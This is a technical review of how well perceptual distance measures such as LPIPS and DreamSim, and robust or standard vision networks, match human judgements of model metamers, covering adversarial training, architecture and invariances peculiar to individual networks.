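*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS, a measure designed to predict which of two images people will find more similar to a third. It uses the activations of a network already trained to classify photographs, such as AlexNet or VGG.

1. Run both images through the network and record the activations at several layers (five convolutional layers for AlexNet and VGG).
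2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of filter activations so that its length is 1.
3. Subtract one image's scaled list from the other's at the same position.
4. Multiply each filter's difference by that filter's weight, then square the results and add them up.
5. Average over the positions in each layer, and add up the averages for all the layers.

As a formula, this is

d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖ wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ − a′ₗₚ) ‖²

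Here l is a layer with Nₗ positions, p is one of those positions, and aₗₚ and a′ₗₚ are the scaled activations for the two images. The list wₗ holds the weights, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.

LPIPS scales the filter responses at each position to length 1 before comparing two images. Suppose a layer has two filters, which at one position respond to the first image with 3 and 4 and to the second with 4 and 3. Dividing each pair by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With both weights at 1, the squared differences add up to 0.08. Lowering the second filter's weight to 0.5 cuts its share from 0.04 to 0.01, because the weight is applied before squaring, and the total falls to 0.05. If the second image had produced 6 and 8, both pairs would scale to (0.6, 0.8) and the distance would be zero, so LPIPS ignores the overall strength of the response at a position.

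The weights come from human judgements. Zhang's group distorted 64-by-64-pixel patches of photographs by blurring them, shifting them, adding noise or passing them through image-processing networks. Online workers saw each patch with two distorted versions and chose the one that looked more like the original. Training then adjusted the weights (1,472 for VGG), but not the classifier itself, so that the distances predicted these choices as well as possible.

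People often disagree on this task. If 80% of them prefer one version, two people picked at random agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Across the test sets, people agreed with each other 73.9% of the time on average. A plain pixel comparison matched their choices 63.2% of the time, and AlexNet's features matched them 68.9% of the time before any fitting. On the output of real image-processing software, fitting the weights added only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Most of LPIPS's agreement with people therefore comes from features that the classifier learned without human similarity judgements.

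### LPIPS and people on the same metamers

Nanda's group tested four versions of LPIPS, based on AlexNet or VGG16, each with and without the fitting to human judgments. They used the same prior-free images and the same two tasks as with their human observers. The first task was to decide whether a generated image was closer to its target or its seed, and the second was to match it to one of three targets. In both tasks, the answer was the option with the smallest LPIPS distance to the generated image. All scores are percentages.

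| Data | Network | Training | Target or seed: people | Target or seed: LPIPS | Matching: people | Matching: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | Robust | 99.5 | 53.6 | 99.5 | 71.2 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | Robust | 95.5 | 59.4 | 91.8 | 70.3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | Robust | 93.2 | 53.4 | 96.0 | 65.3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | Standard | 5.3 | 0.4 | 38.4 | 35.4 |
| CIFAR10 | DenseNet121 | Robust | 98.7 | 91.8 | 97.6 | 91.9 |
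| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | Robust | 96.0 | 87.3 | 97.5 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR10 | InceptionV3 | Robust | 82.0 | 54.1 | 84.5 | 74.9 |
| CIFAR10 | VGG16 | Robust | 38.8 | 4.0 | 55.4 | 46.1 |
| CIFAR10 | DenseNet121 | Standard | 9.8 | 0.1 | 42.4 | 37.1 |

LPIPS separates robust from standard ImageNet networks about as clearly as people do. In the target-or-seed task, the robust networks all score at least 53%, while the standard ones score at most about 1%.

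The scores for robust ImageNet networks are far too low, however. For ResNet50, the four versions average 53.6 with a standard deviation of 20.6 points, so none can have scored above 90, well below the human score of 99.5. Static left over from the seed can't fully explain this gap, because the matching task doesn't include the seed as an option, and LPIPS still got 29% of ResNet50's images wrong there. People got almost all of them right.

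Picture size may be part of the reason. Zhang's group chose small patches partly so that people would judge low-level similarity rather than meaning. CIFAR10's pictures are even smaller, at 32 pixels square, and on them LPIPS comes within 10 points of people for the two best networks. An ImageNet picture is large enough to show a recognisable dog whose fur and background differ from the target's at almost every position.

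On CIFAR10, LPIPS ranks the four robust networks in the same order as people do in both tasks. On ImageNet, it ranks VGG16 first in the target-or-seed task, while people rank ResNet50 first. The three LPIPS scores are within 6 points of each other, much less than the spread between versions, so their order means little.

LPIPS can greatly underestimate how well a network matches human perception. The robust CIFAR10 VGG16 scored 4.0% on LPIPS, which would suggest that adversarial training had done almost nothing for it, but people judged 38.8% of its images closer to the target. Nanda and colleagues call LPIPS a reliable proxy because it orders networks much as people do. That is fair for differences as large as the one between standard and robust training, but not for deciding which of two robust networks is closer to human perception, or how close either one is.

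### Judging networks by a distance built from networks

A distance computed from a network's activations can't reflect differences between images that the activations leave out. In the two-pixel example, the target (3, 5) and the metamer (7, 1) have the same sum, so a distance based on the sum would be zero. Every metamer of that network would count as a match for its target, however different the two looked.

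LPIPS can fail in the same way when the tested layer is one of the layers it uses. Suppose researchers generate a metamer from AlexNet's third convolutional layer and score it with the AlexNet version of LPIPS. Because the metamer matches the original image at the third layer, it also matches at the fourth and fifth, so three of the five terms in the distance are close to zero regardless of how the metamer looks to people.

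Nanda's group largely avoided this problem by matching the penultimate layer, which comes after all the layers that LPIPS reads. The standard ImageNet VGG16 scored 0 in the target-or-seed task even though two of the four versions of LPIPS use a VGG16. A subtler bias may remain, because AlexNet and VGG16 are standard networks, which respond strongly to patterns that people barely notice. Traces of such patterns in a robust network's metamers could increase the LPIPS distance without making the images look less similar to people, which would fit the low scores in the table.

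Using a better classifier inside LPIPS doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting human choices. Zhang and colleagues found that networks with better features for classification tended to predict human choices better, with a correlation of 0.64. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) reports that later work found this relationship can reverse. The paper proposes a distance that uses no deep features. Such a distance would be a useful check on LPIPS scores for metamers because it shares no learned features with the networks under test.

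Using many measures at once only partly solves the problem. Lukas and colleagues scored their metamers with nine measures, but three of these, including LPIPS, rely on trained networks. A smooth blur with no recognisable object would score well on another, total variation.

### Newer distances and optimised images

LPIPS compares images patch by patch. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) sought a distance that also reflects layout, pose and the objects in a scene. They used a diffusion model to generate 100,000 sets of three images, using one prompt per set, such as "An image of a" followed by a category. Over up to ten rounds, people chose which of two images was more similar to the third, and the researchers dropped every set on which people disagreed. The remaining 20,019 sets form the NIGHTS dataset.

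DreamSim combines the features of three large networks, CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open-source version of CLIP) and DINO, which learned from unlabelled images. Fu's group adjusted under 1% of the networks' parameters to fit the human choices. DreamSim then agreed with people on 96.2% of the image sets used for testing. NIGHTS contains only cases on which everyone agreed, so this figure isn't comparable with the 73.9% agreement between people on Zhang's patches.

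DreamSim's agreement with people collapses when someone optimises an image to mislead it. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) took the image to which the other two are compared and searched for an alteration that would reverse which of the two the measure rated as closer. They changed no pixel by more than 4/255 of its range. In the table, BAPPS is Zhang's collection of patches, and guessing would score 50%.

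| Distance | NIGHTS, unaltered | NIGHTS, optimised | BAPPS, unaltered | BAPPS, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| LPIPS with adversarial training | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| Robust CLIP | 90.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| Robust CLIP fitted to NIGHTS | 95.3 | 85.6 | 74.9 | 30.2 |

Adversarial training also made CLIP agree better with people on unaltered images, although it usually reduces a network's accuracy somewhat. But on the optimised patches, even the best distance measure in the table did worse than guessing.

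These attacks are a harsher test than ordinary metamers, because they optimise the image against the distance measure itself. Prior-free generation optimises an image only against the network under test, so a distance measure built from other networks may be more reliable there. The adversarial loss that Nanda's group used is closer to Croce's attacks, because it targets LPIPS directly.

No one seems to have published a comparison of DreamSim or the robust CLIP distances with human judgements of metamers. A robust distance looks like the better candidate for replacing observers, but its scores on NIGHTS can't establish that, because NIGHTS consists of natural-looking pictures and many metamers look like static.

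### Brain predictions and unusual pictures

Researchers could avoid new experiments if a network's existing scores predicted how well people recognise its metamers. Feather and colleagues tested two such scores across 26 visual networks: how well a network predicted brain responses, and how accurately it classified unusual pictures such as line drawings. They found that neither predicted human recognition, though the evidence against a link is stronger for accuracy on unusual pictures.

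The brain comparison included too few networks to establish whether brain scores predict how recognisable a network's metamers are. With 26 networks and a correction for testing four brain areas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant, so a moderate one could easily have gone undetected. The networks' brain scores were also fairly similar, while the recognisability of their metamers varied a great deal, so the scores couldn't explain much of that variation even in a larger sample.

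For the unusual pictures, both correlations were slightly negative. With 26 networks, a correlation near −0.16 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.5 to 0.25. A weak positive link is therefore possible, but not one strong enough to usefully predict human recognition.

The group repeated the brain comparison with 17 networks for hearing, using brain scans of eight people listening to natural sounds. The correlation was −0.06 across the whole auditory cortex and 0.58 (P = 0.08 after correction) in a region that responds to speech, where measurement noise limited the highest achievable correlation to about 0.78. A link in that region is plausible because the networks had learned to recognise spoken words, and a larger set of networks might confirm it.

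### Similarity judgements on natural images

Many researchers measure how closely a network matches human perception by comparing its similarity scores for natural images with people's similarity judgments. In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects, such as a gorilla, an engine and asparagus, and picks the one least like the others. The largest collection of these choices, THINGS, covers 1,854 kinds of object and contains about 4.7 million choices by more than 12,000 people.

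Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, compared networks with a summary of these choices that describes each object by 66 numbers. The test used 1,484 objects, which form about 1.1 million pairs. For each pair, they calculated how much the two objects differed in the network's activations and in the human descriptions. The network's score is the rank correlation between the two lists of differences. This score depends only on the order of the differences, so a network can score well even if it represents all the objects as much more alike than people do.

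The best network in Mehta and Bonner's comparison had learned to sort photographs into eight broad classes, which they created by splitting ImageNet in half along each of the three main directions in which CLIP's representations vary. The network matched human judgements better than the same design trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and better than CLIP and DINOv3, a recent self-supervised network. Even networks trained with broad classes on 1% of the photographs matched them better than the 1,000-category network trained on all the photographs. Training on eight hand-made classes, which combined natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, also gave a better match than training on the 1,000 categories.

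The reason seems to be that people's choices depend heavily on broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles, and the eight-class network separates these groups sharply. But little in its training required it to preserve the difference between a robin and a penguin, or between a photograph of a robin and a patch of static that it puts in the same class. Mehta and Bonner collected no new human data, so their study does not show whether people would recognise the network's metamers.

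*Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) points out that human choices in THINGS reflect what objects are as well as how they look. A network could therefore agree with people by grouping bread with asparagus as food. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that similarity judgements depend on context and can be asymmetric, so that A seems more like B than B seems like A. No single distance can reproduce this asymmetry, because a distance is the same in both directions.

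### How agreement on photographs can hide a mismatch

Suppose that in every natural two-pixel image, the right pixel is 2 higher than the left, as in A = (3, 5), B = (4, 6) and C = (9, 11). The network registers only the sum of the pixels, while a viewer sees both. The generated image D = (8, 0) never occurs in nature.

| Pair | Difference for the network | Distance for the viewer |
|---|---|---|
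| A and B | 2 | 1.4 |
| B and C | 10 | 7.1 |
| A and C | 12 | 8.5 |
| A and D | 0 | 7.1 |

The network's distances between the natural images are proportional to the viewer's, so both would pick C as the odd one out. Yet the network does not distinguish A from D, although the viewer sees them as being as far apart as B and C. Testing more natural images would never reveal this mismatch, because the difference between the pixels is the same in all of them.

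Fitting a network to human judgements can make the similarity score even less informative about invariances. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found that fitting a linear transform to the choices in THINGS made the similarity patterns of very different networks more alike. But such a transform cannot remove an invariance. If a photograph t and a patch of static x produce the same activations, so that g(x) = g(t), then W·g(x) = W·g(t) for any transform W. The fitted network will agree better with people on photographs but will keep all the metamers it had before fitting.

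Croce and colleagues found that CLIP's distance agreed with people on 87.2% of the sets in NIGHTS. But when they adjusted a grey image to match CLIP's representation of a photograph, the result was noise. After adversarial training, the same procedure produced a picture with recognisable content, while agreement on NIGHTS rose by only 3.4 points. The researchers judged these example pictures themselves, without a recognition test, but the difference between the pictures is large and the NIGHTS scores barely reflect it.

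## Adversarial training, architecture and data augmentation

The change in CLIP's pictures after adversarial training resembles a result from 2019. Engstrom and colleagues took two unrelated photographs and altered the first until a standard network gave it nearly the same representation in its penultimate layer as the second. It still looked like the first photograph. When they repeated this with a robust ResNet-50, again without a prior, the altered picture came to share the main features of the second photograph, though the match wasn't exact. They got similar results when they started from random noise, and when the target was a structured random pattern or an object from a category missing from the network's training set. Their evidence for the likeness is example pictures that they judged by eye.

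### How adversarial training imposes an invariance

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average error L over labelled pictures, where x is a picture and y is its label. Adversarial training replaces each picture with the worst one nearby:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_θ(x + δ, y) ]

δ is a change to the picture, ε is the limit on its size, and E is the average over the training pictures. A common limit for ImageNet networks is a Euclidean length of 3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a picture, shifts each number by about 2 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Another version limits the change to each number separately, for example to 4 of those steps.

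People barely notice the small image changes used in adversarial training, so Engstrom's group describe the method as a way to impose an invariance that people already have, much as the designers of convolutional networks built in tolerance to shifts in position. They call it a prior on what the network learns. This differs from a natural-image prior, which acts on the generated picture after training, so a search through a robust network can still be done without one.

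This explanation is incomplete, because it covers only changes smaller than ε, and metamers usually differ from their targets by much more. Engstrom and colleagues found that the effect of training extends well beyond ε. They repeated the matching while limiting how much the picture could change from its starting point. A small change was enough for a close match with the standard network, but a close match with the robust network required changes much larger than ε.

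### Human recognition of robust networks' metamers

Feather and colleagues tested the improvement on people. They generated metamers from five robust networks, three ResNet50s and two AlexNets, and from standard versions of both. They also trained control networks on images with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones. Training on random changes does little to protect a network from adversarial examples, so they used these controls to test whether any small change to the training images would have the same effect.

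Twenty people did the 16-category task for each design. They recognised the metamers of all five robust networks more often than those of the standard networks (F above 104, P < 0.0001) and the matching controls (F above 121, P < 0.0001). The benefit therefore comes from training on the most damaging changes. Smoothness doesn't explain the benefit either, because adding a total variation penalty to the search for a standard AlexNet's metamers helped less than adversarial training did.

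People recognised metamers from the final stage of a robust AlexNet about as often as metamers from the third convolutional stage of a control AlexNet. They recognised the control network's final-stage metamers only at chance. But late-stage metamers from every robust network were still not fully recognisable, even with only 16 answers to choose from.

Adversarial training also helped networks that recognise spoken words, but how much depended on where the researchers applied the changes. When they altered the sound wave, people recognised more metamers from four of the five robust networks, but the fifth showed no reliable gain (P = 0.59). When they altered the cochleagram instead, the gains were larger for both network designs. Feather's group suggest that changes at an intermediate stage may sometimes work better than changes to the input.

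### Whether robustness itself is the cause

If robustness makes metamers recognisable, more robust networks should have more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues measured robustness as accuracy on adversarial examples relative to accuracy on ordinary pictures. Across 26 visual networks, the correlation between robustness and the recognisability of final-stage metamers was 0.73 (P < 0.001). Most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training, so it could reflect anything else that such training changes.

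They therefore tested 25 adversarially trained networks from a public robustness benchmark. These varied considerably in both respects, but the correlation was only 0.31 and not significant (P = 0.099). With 25 networks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.6, which rules out a very close relationship but not a moderate one. The speech networks showed a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.63 across all 17 and no obvious relationship among the robust ones.

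Better evidence comes from two modified AlexNets whose design makes them robust. The first, LowpassAlexNet, reduces *aliasing*, an error that occurs when a layer keeps some values and drops their neighbours. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between 0 and 1. If the layer keeps every second value, it gets either all 0s, as in a black row, or all 1s, as in a white row, depending on where it starts. If it averages neighbouring values first, it gets 0.5 wherever it starts, as in a grey row.

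Without the averaging, the layer responds to fine stripes as if they were black or white, a mistake people would not make. LowpassAlexNet still discards the stripes, but the averaging makes the layer respond as if they were grey, which is how people see stripes that are too fine to make out.

The second network, VOneAlexNet, begins with a block modelled on the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The block has fixed filters that respond to edges and stripes, and the researchers added noise to its responses during training. Both networks were more robust than the ordinary AlexNet, and the researchers found no reliable difference in robustness between them (P > 0.1 for every type of attack).

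LowpassAlexNet and VOneAlexNet are about equally robust, but twenty people recognised far more of LowpassAlexNet's metamers (F = 71.7, P < 0.0001). The advantage was mainly at intermediate stages, with little improvement at the final stage. Something besides robustness therefore affects how recognisable metamers are, though robustness may matter too. Avoiding aliasing seems to be part of the explanation.

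### Architecture and ordinary data augmentation

Nanda and colleagues compared more training methods, using prior-free images and LPIPS in place of human observers. They concluded that the most helpful choices were residual connections, adversarial changes of limited Euclidean length to the training pictures, and a contrastive loss, which trains a network to give two versions of the same picture similar representations. The evidence is strongest for adversarial training. On CIFAR10, they tried ordinary adversarial training and two variants, TRADES and MART, which balance errors on unaltered and adversarial pictures. The adversarially trained networks scored considerably better than standard ones, with VGG16 as the main exception.

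They also trained networks with and without ordinary data augmentation (random flips, rotations and colour changes). All the networks in the table had adversarial training, and the scores are target-or-seed percentages from LPIPS. CIFAR100 is a collection like CIFAR10 but with 100 categories.

| Data | Ordinary augmentation | ResNet18 | DenseNet121 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
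| CIFAR10 | Yes | 76.50 | 93.50 | 0.25 | 24.25 |
| CIFAR10 | No | 30.00 | 93.75 | 1.00 | 12.25 |
| CIFAR100 | Yes | 82.50 | 88.00 | 58.75 | 69.25 |
| CIFAR100 | No | 81.50 | 89.75 | 46.25 | 84.75 |

On CIFAR10, the two networks with skip connections, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, score far higher than the others. VGG16 scores close to 0 despite its adversarial training, although people rated it much higher. The evidence for skip connections is weaker on the other datasets. On CIFAR100, InceptionV3 without augmentation beats ResNet18, and on ImageNet the robust VGG16 has a slightly higher LPIPS score than either ResNet. The four architectures also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show that skip connections cause the higher scores.

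Lukas and colleagues found a different effect of architecture when they matched images to several robust networks at once. Images matched to four robust transformers looked natural, but other networks recognised them poorly. Other networks could still recognise images matched to three robust convolutional networks. A natural appearance is therefore a poor guide to whether other networks can recognise the target's content in an image.

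Ordinary augmentation clearly helped one robust network, the CIFAR10 ResNet18, whose score rose by more than 46 points. It made little difference to most other robust networks, and the CIFAR100 InceptionV3 did worse with it. It didn't help standard networks, and even with stronger augmentation that included blurring and conversion to greyscale, three of the four standard CIFAR10 networks scored 0 and the fourth scored 1. People are also invariant to flips and colour changes, so imposing just any human invariance isn't enough.

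To study the contrastive loss, Nanda's group trained a ResNet18 with SimCLR and added adversarial changes. Since SimCLR uses no labels, they chose the change that moved the representation furthest:

x′ = argmax ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Training then pulled the two representations together. This network matched or beat the best supervised robust network early and midway through training on CIFAR10, and the pattern on CIFAR100 was similar. The group doesn't report a lead at the end of training, so the evidence that a contrastive loss produces a better finished network is weak. Feather's group had found in tests with people that self-supervised training without adversarial changes doesn't fix late-stage metamers.

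### A robust ResNet50 that scored zero

One result in the appendix complicates the general claim that adversarial training helps. Retraining ImageNet networks takes a lot of compute, so Nanda and colleagues tested augmentation on them with Free Adversarial Training, a faster method that uses each backpropagation sweep to update both the weights and the adversarial change to the image. The ResNet50 trained this way scored 0, with or without ordinary augmentation, while the robust ResNet50 in their main comparison, which other researchers had trained, scored 51.

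The apparent benefit of augmentation on ImageNet comes from only one of the four versions of LPIPS. The ResNet18 trained by the method that needs less compute scored 13.00 with augmentation and 0.75 without it, which the group takes as evidence that augmentation is crucial for this network. But the standard deviation of the higher score is 22.52, which is possible only if one version gave 52 and the other three gave 0.

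The two ResNet50s differed in the limits placed on image changes during training, as well as in the amount of computation used. The method that needed less computation limited the change to each pixel value to 4/255, while the other limited the Euclidean length of the change to 3. The type of limit probably doesn't fully explain the result, because Feather's robust ResNet50s included networks trained with per-pixel limits, and people recognised more of their metamers too. LPIPS may also be a poor measure here. It scored the main robust ResNet50 far lower than people did, so people might see some likeness in images that LPIPS scores at 0. Without a human test, the result suggests only that the effects of adversarial training can differ a lot, even for the same architecture and the same photographs.

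### Why training on small changes affects distant images

The two-pixel example suggests how training on tiny changes could alter where a long search ends. In that example, the right pixel of every natural image is 2 higher than the left, as in A = (3, 5) and C = (9, 11). One network outputs x₁ + x₂, and another outputs 11x₁ − 9x₂. On natural images, the second output is always 20 lower than the first, so the two networks separate them equally well, and ordinary training does not favor either network.

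Adversarial training does. The most damaging change of length ε shifts the output by ε times the length of the list of weights, which is about 1.4ε for the first network and 14.2ε for the second. Now start from the photograph C and search for an image that gives the same output as A:

| Output of the network | Image the search reaches | Distance moved from C |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | (3, 5) | 8.5 |
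| 11x₁ − 9x₂ | (8.35, 11.53) | 0.8 |

Engstrom and colleagues found that robust and standard networks differ when a search starts from one image, C, and changes it until the network's output matches its output for another image, A. With a robust network the search reaches A, but with a standard network it stops close to C even though the outputs match.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, develop this idea for real networks. They distinguish changes that turn one natural image into another from changes that lead away from natural images. Adversarial training discourages sensitivity to both, but a network needs the first kind of sensitivity to tell photographs apart, so training mainly removes the second. The remaining derivatives point mainly towards other natural images, and following them adds natural-looking structure. Srinivas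 and colleagues prove that, for very small random changes, low sensitivity to unnatural changes is equivalent to having derivatives that point mainly towards other natural images.

They then trained ResNet18s on CIFAR10 to different levels of robustness. As robustness increased, the networks first became less sensitive to unnatural changes, while their sensitivity to natural ones stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point, they lost sensitivity to natural changes too, and accuracy fell steeply. The networks' derivatives were most similar to those of a diffusion model at an intermediate level of robustness, as measured by LPIPS. Penalising large derivatives and training with random smoothing gave similar results, so the effect isn't specific to adversarial training. If some of Feather's robust networks were past the point where robustness helps most, that might also help explain the weak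 correlation among them. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must work this way.

Conversely, when Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks directly to have derivatives that look meaningful to people, the networks became more robust (*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*).

This explanation raises a problem for the metamer test. In the two-pixel example, the robust network still gives (8, 0) the same output as A, and a search from the seed (6, 0) still stops at (7, 1). After training, a search from a natural image is more likely to end at a natural image, but a whole line of unnatural images still shares A's output. Similarly, in deep networks, derivatives that favour natural structure could steer the search towards the recognisable images among those that share an output. Feather's group knew of no reason to expect such a bias when comparing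 networks, but these derivatives may be one. Robust networks' metamers could then improve more than their invariances do.

Trained decoders provide a partial check, because they don't use the classifier's derivatives to produce an image. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained decoders of the same design to reconstruct photographs from the last convolutional layer of a standard and a robust AlexNet. When they trained the decoders only to reduce pixel error, reconstructions from the robust network were 2.3 decibels more accurate on average, or about 40% less squared pixel error. VGG-16 and a residual network also gave better reconstructions after adversarial training. Robust layers therefore seem to keep more usable detail about photographs, but these results provide little evidence about unnatural images that have the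 same representations as photographs.

### How many images a robust network puts in each class

In 2026, another explanation shifted attention from the path of the search to the number of images that a network accepts. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how varied the images are that a network confidently assigns to one class. They started from random noise, raised the probability of the class until it passed 90%, and repeated this many times. They then computed the variance λ of the finished images along each principal direction and combined these into an effective number of dimensions:

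d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the images varied equally in three directions and not at all in any other, d would be 3. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and for a standard network d was about 3,060. For the most robust networks it was about 250, and for real photographs of one class it was about 10. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy on adversarial examples had lower d.

The finished images nearly always looked like noise. The researchers saw recognisable animals only in images from the most robust networks, and only for the classes with the lowest d. One network classified 43% of pictures correctly under attack, but none of its images were recognisable. This could explain how adversarial training can greatly shrink the set of matching images without making a typical member recognisable.

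However, using this measurement to explain the finding is partly circular. A standard network classifies random noise as a cat after only a slight change, so the finished images are still almost entirely noise, which varies in nearly every direction. A high d may therefore reflect how little the search had to change the noise. The images are also less closely matched than metamers, because they share only a confident class label and not a full representation.

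### Robust networks and human category boundaries

Adversarial training constrains a network only on images very close to its training pictures. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied images further away. They used an image generator trained on photographs to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers labelled differently. One classifier might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

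The four classifiers used to generate the pictures agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants predicted those choices at least 85% of the time. The average across the four classifiers had to be 50%, because the two in each pair always gave opposite answers and a person could agree with only one. But a classifier with human-like boundaries could have agreed with people nearly every time, and simulations by Reznik's group put its expected agreement at 85% or more.

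The results for 17 other robust classifiers are easier to interpret because these classifiers weren't used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The generator favours object-like pictures, so unfamiliar static can't explain the gap. The study included no standard networks, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training helped. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found a comparable gap with monkeys. Nine robust networks agreed closely with one another but diverged from responses in two visual areas of the macaque brain.

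Among the 17 classifiers, the more robust ones did not agree better with people. Reznik and colleagues therefore expect that further gains on the usual robustness benchmark won't by themselves bring networks' categories closer to human ones. They suggest training classifiers to model what the images in each class look like, which would give the classifiers some guidance about images very unlike any photograph. Nobody has yet tested whether this produces more human-like boundaries on ImageNet.

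## Invariances peculiar to one network

When people can't recognise a network's metamers, the fault may be common to networks in general or peculiar to that one. Suppose the network classifies a patch of static as a goldfinch. If networks in general discard something that people rely on, other networks should classify the static the same way. They should fail to recognise it, as people do, if each network has invariances of its own. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because a shared fault would suggest a common cause, such as the training photographs or the type of training, while faults that vary between networks would suggest that they result partly from chance differences in training.

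The two-pixel example shows how the second case can arise. Suppose again that the right pixel of every natural image is 2 higher than the left. One network outputs the sum of the pixels. Another ignores the right pixel and outputs twice the left one plus 2. The two networks agree on every natural image, with outputs such as 8 for (3, 5) and 20 for (9, 11). But the sum network also outputs 8 for (7, 1), while the left-pixel network outputs 16. The sum network's invariance is *idiosyncratic* if neither people nor other networks share it.

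### Showing one network's metamers to the others

Feather and colleagues tested for invariances peculiar to one network using the metamers they had already shown to people. For each visual network, they had 28 other networks sort its metamers into the same 16 categories, then averaged the 28 networks' accuracy.

The other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from the standard and self-supervised ResNet50s. They did better with metamers from the robust ResNet50s (P < 0.0001 against either group) and from the intermediate stages of LowpassAlexNet, which averages neighbouring values before dropping any. The same changes had made metamers easier for people to recognise. Across 219 stages of the visual networks, recognition by other networks correlated strongly with recognition by people. The correlation was also strong across 144 stages of the speech networks.

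*Evaluating Machine Learning Models of Sensory Systems*, Feather's doctoral thesis, which includes this work, attributes the mismatch with people to invariances specific to individual networks. The correlation by itself is weaker support for this than it looks, because depth alone would make the two sets of scores fall together across the 219 stages. Metamers from early stages are near-copies that any observer can recognise, while those from late stages mostly resemble static. Comparisons between networks of the same design are better evidence, because the depth is the same and only the training or filtering differs.

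A failure in this test is also more conclusive than a success. A second network that gives the metamer and its target different labels cannot share the first network's invariance, but one that gives them the same label may still represent them quite differently.

Feather's group also conclude that adversarial training removes some of a network's peculiar invariances, because other networks did better on the robust networks' metamers. If the training had only replaced one set of peculiar invariances with another, the other networks would still have failed on these metamers.

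Even the standard speech network's metamers transferred to other networks better than those of the standard visual network. The group suggest this is because all the speech networks begin with the same fixed cochleagram, so they all lose whatever that step discards. The group also say that if other networks can predict which metamers people will fail to recognise, researchers can screen a new network cheaply before paying for a human experiment.

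### Measuring the invariances that two networks share

A category label is a coarse measure of whether a network treats two images alike. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) introduces a measure that compares whole representations, called STIR ("similarity through inverted representations"). It needs a reference network, m₁, and a second network, m₂.

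1. Take a set of photographs, X.
2. For each photograph, start from random pixel values and generate an image that matches it in m₁, without a prior. These images form the set X′.
3. Run both sets through m₂.
4. Measure how similar m₂'s representations of X are to its representations of X′.
5. Repeat with k samples of photographs and average the results.

As a formula,

STIR(m₂ | m₁) = (1/k) Σ CKA( m₂(X), m₂(X′) )

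Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a standard index, from 0 to 1, of how similarly two sets of representations arrange images relative to one another. When each image is represented by a single number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of numbers. Researchers normally use it to compare two networks' responses to the same photographs. STIR uses it to compare one network's responses to photographs with the same network's responses to another network's metamers.

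The metamers below match each target in the two-pixel sum network. Each descent started from a different seed.

| Target | Output of either network | Metamer for the sum network | Left-pixel network's output for the metamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 8 | (7, 1) | 16 |
| (4, 6) | 10 | (5, 5) | 12 |
| (9, 11) | 20 | (7, 13) | 16 |

The usual comparison gives a CKA of 1 because both networks output 8, 10 and 20 for the targets. STIR compares those outputs with 16, 12 and 16, and gives 0.13.

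STIR depends on which network is the reference. A network that gives the same output for every image shares all the invariances of any other network, but hardly any other network shares all the invariances of this constant one. A symmetric index can't capture this difference because it gives the same score whichever network is the reference.

### Two networks that differ only in their random start

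Nanda's group trained pairs of ResNet18s on CIFAR10 that differed only in their random starting weights, and measured STIR at the penultimate layer with 1,000 photographs. The table also shows the share of matched images that both networks labeled the same way.

| Images matched in | Network tested | STIR | Same label | Usual CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, second start | Standard, first start | 0.605 | 52% | 0.967 |
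| Standard, first start | Standard, second start | 0.562 | 35% | 0.967 |
| Robust, second start | Robust, first start | 0.934 | 89% | 0.937 |
| Robust, first start | Robust, second start | 0.939 | 90% | 0.937 |
| Standard | Robust | 0.405 | 14% | 0.536 |
| Robust | Standard | 0.509 | 56% | 0.536 |

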